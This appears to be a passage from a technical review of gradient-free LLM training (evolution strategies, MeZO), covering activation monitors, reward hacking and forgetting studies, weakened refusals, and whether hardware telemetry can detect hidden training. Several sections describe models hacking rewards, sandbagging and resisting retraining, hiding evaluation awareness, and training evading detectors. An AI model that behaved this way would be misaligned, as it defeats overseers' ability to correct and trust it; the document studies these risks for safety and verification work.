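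Here w is a randomly sampled set of weights, ℓ(x; w) is the loss on training example x, and φ is the quantity the auditor wants to explain, such as the loss on a suspicious answer. The covariance is large when ℓ and φ rise and fall together across the sampled models. The sampler uses gradients to stay among models that fit the training data well, whereas ES noise is equally strong in all directions. ES training already produces a population of models, but this is a cruder sample, and its value as a safety monitor has not yet been shown.

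### Reading activations

Activations can still be inspected in full, because every forward pass computes them. The provider has to save them or run a monitor on them before the machine discards them. Activations computed during a training step come from a perturbed copy of the model, but a separate forward pass through the current model gives its own activations.

Inspecting activations matters more as outputs and written reasoning become less informative. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, including monitors that inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation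 from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Using such a tool takes only forward passes, but building it can require backward passes. For example, researchers build the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into the concepts they represent, by averaging derivatives over many positions in texts (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The finished lens is a single matrix per layer, so a team could build it on a large machine and then use it on inference-only hardware. To build one for an integer-only model, the team would have to approximate the derivatives. As training changes the model, the team also needs to check that a tool built for the starting weights still works.

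| Evidence | Gradient-based run | Gradient-free run | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and reward curves | Available | Available for perturbed copies; the current model needs extra passes | Training records |
| Outputs and written reasoning | Available in reinforcement learning; otherwise sampled separately | Available if the reward scores generated answers; otherwise sampled separately | Saved answers or queries to checkpoints |
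| Activations | Available | Available | Weights, or a monitor run by the provider |
| Per-example gradients | Usually need a separate calculation | Need a separate calculation; slopes along z are available | Weights for gradients; per-example losses for slopes |
| Gradient size | Available | Estimated from projected gradients | Training records |
| Gradient direction | Available | Needs a separate calculation | Gradient records or weights |
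| Optimiser state | Adam's running averages | Absent in plain MeZO and ES | The provider's saved state |
| Weight changes | Available between saved checkpoints | Available at any step with a step log, but noisier | Weights |
| Influence estimates | Calculated from gradients or losses | Calculated from losses, or from gradients if the model is differentiable | Training data, plus checkpoints or per-example losses |
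| Drift in update direction | Calculated from checkpoints | Calculated from checkpoints, with new thresholds | Weights |
| Behaviour of nearby models | Needs a separate test | Available from an ES population | Scores and outputs of each copy |

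## Effects on reward hacking, forgetting and safety behaviour

A model trained with an evolution strategy (ES) may differ from one trained with reinforcement learning in ways that the reward does not measure. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports that ES is less prone to reward hacking, and infers that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the base model's "ethical guardrails". The experiment behind this inference rewarded models only for short answers. Later studies found that ES can damage abilities that the reward does not measure, which gives some reason to doubt that it would preserve guardrails.

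### An experiment on short answers

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions more briefly, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

Both lengths are in characters, and nothing checks whether the answer is right. One training prompt asks for 3 + 5, and the other asks whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The shortest correct answer to the first is "8", so any single character earns the full reward. The test used eight different prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France.

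ES used a population of 30 and GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt. Both ran for 1,000 steps, with four runs per setting. In some GRPO runs, the model learned to print a few nonsense symbols instead of words when the reward included no penalty, or only a weak one, for KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved. ES had no such penalty, and none of its runs produced nonsense.

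| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

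The averages leave out models that hacked the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that didn't. They don't show how often GRPO runs hacked the reward or how far the hacked models moved from the base model. Even so, ES reached similar rewards with less divergence, and its results varied much less from run to run.

The table rescales the reward so that 1 is perfect and 0 means an answer 2,000 characters too long or too short. The best ES setting scored 0.919, so its answers were about 160 characters off on average, although the ideal answer to the question about France has only five. Nonsense of the right length would have scored higher. ES may have avoided this hack, or it may not have optimised hard enough to find it. A longer run would help to tell which.

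GRPO's learning rate was also five times that of the same paper's GRPO runs on Countdown with the VERL library. The paper reports similar conclusions with other learning rates, but all this evidence comes from one model, two training prompts and one easy hack.

### Hacks that survive perturbation

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* attributes the result to ES improving the average score of many slightly perturbed copies of a model. A hack that works only for one exact set of weights adds little to that average. Suppose the intended behaviour scores 0.7 in every copy. A hack scores 1, but 90% of the copies lose it and score 0.2. The hack's average is then 0.28, so ES favours the intended behaviour.

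If 90% of the copies keep the hack, its average rises to 0.92 and ES favours the hack. Many realistic hacks are probably this robust. For example, any large language model can copy a leaked answer, and small random changes to its weights are unlikely to remove that ability. The protection also depends on the size of the noise, σ. Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES approaches the ordinary gradient when σ is small enough, which implies that the protection then disappears.

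The paper's other explanation is that GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high reward. Under greedy decoding, each perturbed copy in ES always outputs its most probable token, so ES finds a hack only if at least one copy produces it without random sampling. This should make ES less likely to find rare hacks, but it does not protect against a hack that the model already tends towards.

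Some older evidence supports the idea that ES finds robust solutions. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues trained networks of about 167,000 weights, some with ES and others with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point. The ES networks withstood changes to their weights better. But a network can be robust in this sense and still be dishonest about its task or pursue the wrong goal.

Gradient-free training does not by itself protect against reward hacking. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared methods of finding loopholes in sets of rules, including reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt, which evolves the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. EvoPrompt found 53% of the loopholes in historical cases, against 61% for reinforcement learning. Both found about 52% in synthetic cases, and in fictional cases EvoPrompt found 59% and reinforcement learning 52%.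 A search that uses only scores can therefore be very good at exploiting rules. Any protection in ES has to come from averaging over perturbed weights, which a prompt search does not do.

### Forgetting an earlier ability

Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

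After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from the base model as GRPO had, measured by Euclidean distance. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights within 10⁻⁶ of their starting values, while ES had changed most of them by more than that. Abdi and colleagues concluded that large changes spread across the whole model cause the forgetting. They note that they tracked only one earlier ability, in only one model.

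In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks one after another: Countdown, maths, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text. With 300 steps per task, ES clearly lost accuracy on the earlier tasks. With 100 steps per task, it was about as stable as GRPO on the trained tasks, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, still fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%.

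An instruction-following test gave the opposite result, with ES gaining 2.2 points and GRPO losing 1.3. That test has only 541 prompts, so these changes amount to about 12 and 7 prompts and could be chance. The MMLU result is less likely to be chance because MMLU has over 14,000 questions, but it comes from a single training sequence.

The low KL divergence in the experiment on short answers did not recur either. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on maths, its outputs on the yes-or-no questions shifted by 0.23 nats with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Training on Countdown, the first task, had changed the model's outputs on that task by similar amounts with both methods.

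### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the score. Along these directions, a copy's score does not indicate whether its noise was useful, but the update still adds some of that noise to the model.

Normalising the scores makes this worse. It stretches the differences between copies to the same spread at every step, even when they are tiny and due to chance, so the steps don't shrink once the model has learned the task. In a direction that has no effect on the score, each step moves each weight by a random amount with variance α²/N, where α is the step size and N is the population. For a model with d weights, the squared distance from the start after T steps therefore averages

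α²Td/N

In this experiment α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion, so the squared distance should grow by about 75 per step. The formula therefore predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 174 after all 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all the movement looks like a random walk. GRPO's distances at the same points were 1.0 and 1.8. Its KL penalty cannot explain why it stayed so close to the base model, because Hoy and colleagues had switched the penalty off.

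ES moves the weights about a hundred times as far as GRPO, but most of the extra distance makes no difference to the trained tasks. Mixtures of the final ES and GRPO weights, in various proportions, did about as well as the two models themselves. The distance does affect other abilities. Moving the weights in the direction of the ES update lowered scores on the two general tests about as much as moving them equally far in a random direction. Moving them the same distance in GRPO's direction did more harm, but GRPO's actual update is much smaller.

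A provider that uses ES should therefore stop training soon after the reward levels off, because the model learns little from further steps while its weights keep drifting.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The formula also suggests two remedies, and Cognizant AI Lab, several of whose researchers had worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested both. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, first tried larger populations, which average out more of the noise. They then tried anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values θ₀ after every update:

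θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here λ sets the strength of the pull. If α is 0.0005, as in the original Countdown runs, and λ is 10, each step removes 0.5% of the accumulated change. A pure random walk then levels off at about the distance it would reach in 100 steps without the pull. A second version instead pulls every weight toward its starting value by the same fixed amount, stopping when the weight reaches that value.

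The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown and tested it on six other tasks, with three runs per method. The table gives the changes in percentage points and, for the other tasks, the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, population 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| ES, population 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| ES, population 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |
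| Population 30, proportional pull | +43.8 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |
| Population 30, fixed pull | +44.3 | −0.9 ± 0.6 |

Both remedies removed most of the average loss. A population of 256 needs more than eight times as many evaluations per step as one of 30, while anchored weight decay added only 1–2% to the running time and lowered Countdown accuracy by about one point. Anchored weight decay also leaves the step log usable, because an auditor who has the starting model can reproduce the decay exactly.

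Training with anchored weight decay moved the weights more than ten times as far from the base model as GRPO did, but the model's outputs on the other tasks shifted by a similar amount. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of forgetting, and an auditor who found a large change in the weights would still have to test the model's behaviour.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe the forgetting as drift that often reverses itself. In one run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points in the first 300 steps and then recovered completely. But across three runs of ordinary ES, accuracy ended 8.2 points lower on average, so a provider can't count on the recovery. They also found forgetting with GRPO, where training on logic problems considerably reduced the model's accuracy on grade-school maths. Across all settings, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30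 and +0.3 for GRPO.

### Training without catastrophic forgetting

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found little forgetting without either remedy. Using a population of 32, they trained three models on grade-school maths and a fourth on harder maths. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the first three models' average accuracy on five tasks outside the training data changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points. The fourth model's accuracy on four tasks outside maths rose from 42.9% to 44.0%.

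Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples, whereas Ba and colleagues went through full training sets once or twice. This explanation is plausible, but the choice of task could also explain the difference. Abdi and colleagues trained on Countdown, while Schweighofer and colleagues trained on grade-school maths and saw no pronounced average forgetting, even with only 200 examples. A study that varied only the number of Countdown examples could separate these explanations.

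The August paper also states that ES preserved other abilities better than GRPO. This holds if the model gets 32 attempts at each question and needs only one correct answer. By that measure, the average score on the five other tasks rose with ES and fell with GRPO for all three models trained on grade-school maths. GRPO did better when the model had only one attempt, with average gains of 0.7, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

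The difference arises because GRPO tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, while ES keeps more of the original variety. If a model trained with ES can also still produce rare harmful answers, a safety test that samples one answer per prompt could easily miss them.

Ba and colleagues also found that most of the weight changes contribute little to the trained task. When they reset the smallest changes to zero, accuracy fell noticeably only after they removed a large share. This fits the random-walk explanation, but they tested only the trained task, and changes that don't affect maths could still affect whether the model refuses a request. Ba and colleagues warn that ES may preserve abilities unevenly when a provider updates a model repeatedly.

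### Refusals and honesty

No published study appears to have measured refusals, honesty or broader misalignment before and after gradient-free training for some other purpose. The claim that ES preserves guardrails is therefore only inferred from the experiment on short answers. The inference is weak because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without hacking any reward. If the training problems contain no harmful requests, a copy that would answer one gets the same score as a copy that would refuse.

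Gradient-based fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats this loss as a form of catastrophic forgetting, found that attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless maths, sentiment and programming data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples. Using gradients to choose examples expected to do less damage helped somewhat, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

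Both of these studies trained models to imitate given answers, which generally causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. ES may differ from both methods, because it moves the weights much further but mostly in random directions, and random changes do less harm than GRPO's changes of the same size. Refusals might therefore survive ES better than the distances suggest, or they might gradually weaken along with general knowledge.

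The closest work on honesty is *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which uses ES to make a model's statements about its own knowledge match whether it can answer correctly. The method may be useful for safety, but because its reward measures a kind of honesty, it can't show whether a model stays honest when a provider uses ES to train it for something else.

Schweighofer and colleagues at Cognizant leave safety to future work, including whether anchored weight decay preserves it. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) describes safety as the next phase of the research. A first test would be easy because Abdi and colleagues have released their ES and GRPO models. Anyone could give the same harmful requests to both models and the original model, then compare the refusals. Until such results exist, a provider that uses ES should run its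 refusal and honesty tests on the unperturbed model throughout training, as it would with any other method.

### A model's influence on its own training

In reinforcement learning, a model partly controls what it learns, because training can only reinforce answers the model produces. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform in specific ways, then tried to restore the missing abilities with reinforcement learning. The models successfully resisted in tasks related to biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on similar tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back their exploration if they have enough information about their training. The models did so more often when they got this information indirectly from their environment.

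With ES and greedy decoding, a random generator selects which weight changes to try, and the model does not influence that selection. A low probability alone does not keep a behaviour out of the search, because a perturbation may make that behaviour the most probable one. But each perturbed copy still determines its own answers, and the update depends entirely on their scores.

Suppose a model recognises the training problems and deliberately gets half of them wrong. If all 30 copies fail on the same problems, their scores are equal and give ES no information about how to change the weights. If the noise weakens the deception in one copy and it answers ten more problems correctly, that copy scores above average and the update moves the weights towards it. ES can therefore reduce deception that small perturbations disrupt, but not deception that is robust to them. Adding noise to sandbagging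 models has often failed to reveal what they can do.

A model could also behave well whenever it recognises training and differently afterwards. All the copies would then earn high rewards, so the scores would not steer training away from the hidden behaviour. Random drift might weaken that behaviour over time, as it might weaken a refusal, but a safety team could not rely on drift to do so. In multi-step tasks, such as searching a company's files, each copy also chooses which files to open, so it still has some control over the situations in which it is scored.

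Jang and colleagues tested their countermeasures against reinforcement learning. Training the same resistant models with ES would show whether random changes to the weights can break resistance that sampling different answers could not.

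## Telling forward-only training from ordinary use of a model

Countries that agree to limit AI training will want to check each other's data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the example of a ban on training runs above an agreed amount of computation. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. National regulators face a similar problem if a company rents chips from a cloud provider and doesn't report what it trains on them.

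Most proposed tests look for physical traces of backpropagation. Gradient-free training leaves fewer of these traces, and some of its steps involve almost the same computation as serving a model.

### The signs of training

A chip that trains a model by backpropagation usually uses much more memory than one serving the same model. MeZO, a forward-only training method, needs no more memory than inference, so memory use doesn't distinguish it from serving.

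Energy use is a second sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it once, because of the backward pass. They argue that a developer can't remove this difference without giving up weight updates, but MeZO is a counterexample because it updates weights without a backward pass.

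The weight update can also reveal that a chip is training a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update is the clearest sign of training in a chip's power draw. They expect memory speed to limit the chip more than calculation speed during the update, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gradient-free training updates weights too, but the amount of weight data it moves varies greatly. For a 14-billion-weight model, Li and Ding calculated that a conventional MeZO-style program moves 1,093 gigabytes of weight data per step, while Infer-ZO moves 1.35. Whether the drop in power remains visible therefore depends on the software as well as the training method.

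When many chips train one model, they compute for a while, then exchange gradients and wait for each other, so the data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. An evolution strategy (ES) also works in rounds, because the trainer needs the scores before updating the weights. Chips that finish early may wait for the slowest copy, so some of this pattern could remain, but the exchange is very short.

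ES exchanges far less data than gradient-based training. At two bytes per weight, the gradient of a 14-billion-weight model takes up 28 gigabytes. In an ES round with 30 copies, one seed and one score per copy take up 240 bytes at four bytes per number. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of chips an especially promising proposal. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside, which can carry users' text but not training gradients. Seeds and scores would easily fit through the slow link. The limit would still hinder gradient-based training across many groups, but inspectors could not assume that it prevents all joint training.

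| Sign | Source in ordinary training | Without backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| High memory use | Activations, gradients and optimiser state | Can be the same as inference |
| Extra energy per text | The backward pass | Each pass costs about the same as inference |
| Brief drop in power | The weight update | Depends on how the software applies updates |
| Regular power rhythm | Gradient exchange and waiting | May remain if chips work in rounds |
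| Heavy traffic between groups of chips | Gradients | Seeds and scores are tiny |

Even in forward-only training, chips that share a model too large for one chip must exchange a lot of data during each forward pass, just as they do when the model serves users.

### What the detection studies tested

Rahman and Tajdari built their June 2026 classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Using 30-second windows of readings, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

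The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of windows that contained no training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips serving users, that would be about 300 false alarms per window, so inspectors would need repeated alarms or other evidence before acting. The researchers also disguised training using 20 families of methods and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It recognised the hardest family only 43% of the time. All these figures assume that the operator cannot falsify the chip's readings, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

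The training runs included full training, LoRA and training split across several chips, but no forward-only training. An appendix includes a test of an image-classification model running only forward passes, but as an example of work that is *not* training. The training detector's accuracy on MeZO or an evolution strategy is therefore unknown. It could be poor, because several of the features the detector uses come from the backward pass.

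Gargiulo and Kulp avoided self-reported readings by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The training runs used full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients from several batches before an update). All of these use backpropagation, so this study also did not test forward-only training.

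#### Power at the level of a data centre

An inspector may be able to install a meter only where power enters a building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training. They used simulated power traces because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. In their model, chips compute for 55–80% of each training step, then use about 30% less power while exchanging gradients. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, but its speed drifts.

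The method divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually from one frame to the next. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of traces from data centres running mainly inference. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Against the most effective disguise tested, the method detected 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same loss.

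These results cover only training in synchronised steps that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times per second. The simulations included no forward-only training, so its detection rate is again unknown. An ES round in which every copy writes a long answer could take minutes, far longer than the cycles the method is designed to detect. The drop in power might also be much smaller without gradients to exchange. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4% on a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for.

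A detected rhythm would not prove that the chips were training a model, either. The researchers warn that ordinary batch work, such as running a model on a large set of test questions, may produce a similar cycle. MeZO scores fixed texts, which is very similar to this kind of work.

#### Looking for departures from declared work

A more general approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag anything else. Kimpson tested this in November on one H200, using 23.4 hours of current recordings (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The detector learned only from periods when the chip was idle, reading prompts or generating text, but it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including disguised training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised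 one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This detector doesn't rely on a description of what training looks like, so it might flag an unfamiliar method. But it can only flag work that differs from what the operator has declared. A MeZO step resembles reading prompts, since both run the model over whole texts, and an ES copy that answers questions resembles ordinary text generation. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete optimiser step, and none of the runs was forward-only. All the AI workloads used the same small model, which has 168 million weights.

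The detector also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. A real data centre runs many kinds of inference and would need much broader recordings, and that breadth could make forward-only training harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

Researchers could study these gaps fairly easily by adding MeZO and ES runs to the existing test sets and comparing them with inference on the same models and texts. Until they do, the published accuracies apply only to training with backpropagation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that classifiers can separate training from inference only while the two leave different signatures, and that these signatures may converge.

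### Recording work and re-running a sample

Inspectors could instead ask the operator to declare what each chip computed, then check some of the declarations by repeating the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system of this kind for rival countries:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data entering and leaving each group of chips, and send the inspectors only hashes of it.
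2. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it, along with a description of the work.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to a sealed computer inside the data centre, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the declared computation.
5. The sealed computer checks whether the work was allowed and releases only the result.

An auditor can rerun the declared model on the declared inputs and compare the result with the recorded output. If an operator declares ordinary inference but runs a perturbed copy of the model, a sufficiently exact rerun will give different numbers. This check depends less on the training method than one that looks for signs of gradient computation in a chip's behavior.

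Comparing only the generated text may not be enough, because a small perturbation often leaves every token unchanged. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes or compressed versions of activations, which would reveal smaller differences. One correct forward pass does not show what the operator later did with its score, so inspectors looking for forward-only training would also have to check where the weights or adapters in each request came from and whether earlier scores determined them.

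Evolution strategies could be easier to record than gradient training in one respect. Cankaya notes that monitoring ordinary training requires either a very large monitored area or devices that can capture the huge flow of gradients between chips. With evolution strategies, a device could easily record every seed and score, which would give inspectors a log of the training steps to replay.

#### Costs

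As with a training log, the number of random checks needed depends on the share of false records. If 0.1% are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. But a small violation in a large data centre may affect far fewer than 0.1% of records.

Cankaya thinks the whole system would have to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. These are targets, since nobody has built the complete system. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed computer, but one system Cankaya cites takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take the chip about 28 days.

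#### Unsolved problems

The rounding differences that complicate replaying a training run also affect inference. Cankaya argues that inspectors can still reproduce the result exactly if the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips and the size of every batch. Making this fast enough for routine inspections remains an engineering problem.

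It is harder to get both sides to trust the sealed computer. The operator must be sure that it will not leak the operator's model, and the inspectors must be sure that it will report violations. Scher and Thiergart call shared trusted computing "a tall order". Cankaya instead proposes that separate computers, each trusted by a different party, check each other's results. The parties also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch is a fault or cheating.

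Sampling the declared work cannot find work that the operator left out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore combine sampling with checks that the declared work accounts for all the available computing time, using power meters among other evidence. These checks do not rely on backpropagation, because forward-only training also takes up chip time. Baker and colleagues still expect the technical methods to be open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, and suggest using whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as well.

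### Whether forward passes count towards legal thresholds

Some laws regulate models according to the computation used to train them. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" as training compute. Forward passes in MeZO and evolution strategies fit this description, because their losses or scores determine the update. This is an interpretation, since the annex on training compute doesn't name forward-only training, but leaving those passes out would be hard to defend.

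The guidelines' treatment of synthetic data supports this reading. A provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the forward passes for all 100. It would be strange to exclude the low-scoring copies in an ES population, especially since they also influence the update. The guidelines do exclude purely diagnostic model evaluations, which would cover testing the unperturbed model to monitor a run, but scoring perturbed copies to train the model would still count.

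Whether tuning only a prompt counts as training is less clear, because it changes no parameters. The Act's broader definition of cumulative compute covers methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", which could include tuning a prompt.

Providers also need the right formula for estimating compute. A common estimate for gradient training is six operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. An ES step with 30 copies that all process the same text takes 60 operations per weight for each token, so the usual formula would give a tenth of the correct figure. Providers can avoid this mistake by estimating compute from their chip usage, which the Commission also allows. The Commission accepts an error of 30% and counts low-precision operations in full.

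Gradient-free methods have so far been used mostly for fine-tuning runs far below these thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission uses 10²³ operations as one indication that a model is general-purpose. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, each MeZO run on OPT-13B would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one twenty-thousandth of that amount. For someone who modifies an existing model, the guidelines set a separate threshold of one third of the original training compute, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely approaches. Counting forward passes therefore closes a possible loophole for large runs but does little to bring small ones under the law.

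### The extra compute needed at scale

Forward-only training is of limited concern today mainly because building a large model this way would take far more computation than using gradients. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a gradient-based run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 800 chip-years. If forward-only training needed 32 times as much computation, as MeZO did in the OPT-13B experiments, the run would take about 25,000 chip-years. Inspectors who account for chip time would be much more likely to notice the missing chips, even if they could not classify the work.

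The multiplier is based on fine-tuning. It could be larger for pretraining, and gradient-free pretraining experiments have so far used models far smaller than the leading ones. But research could reduce the multiplier, so designers of verification systems that take years to develop should not assume it will stay this high.

Fine-tuning is a more immediate problem because it can change a model's behaviour with little compute. MeZO can fine-tune a 13-billion-weight model on one GPU in less than a day, while Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors can miss such a small job and still enforce a rule against large pretraining runs. If developers had to report every change to a deployed model, inspectors would need to catch small jobs too, which would require records of the weights as well as measurements of the chips.
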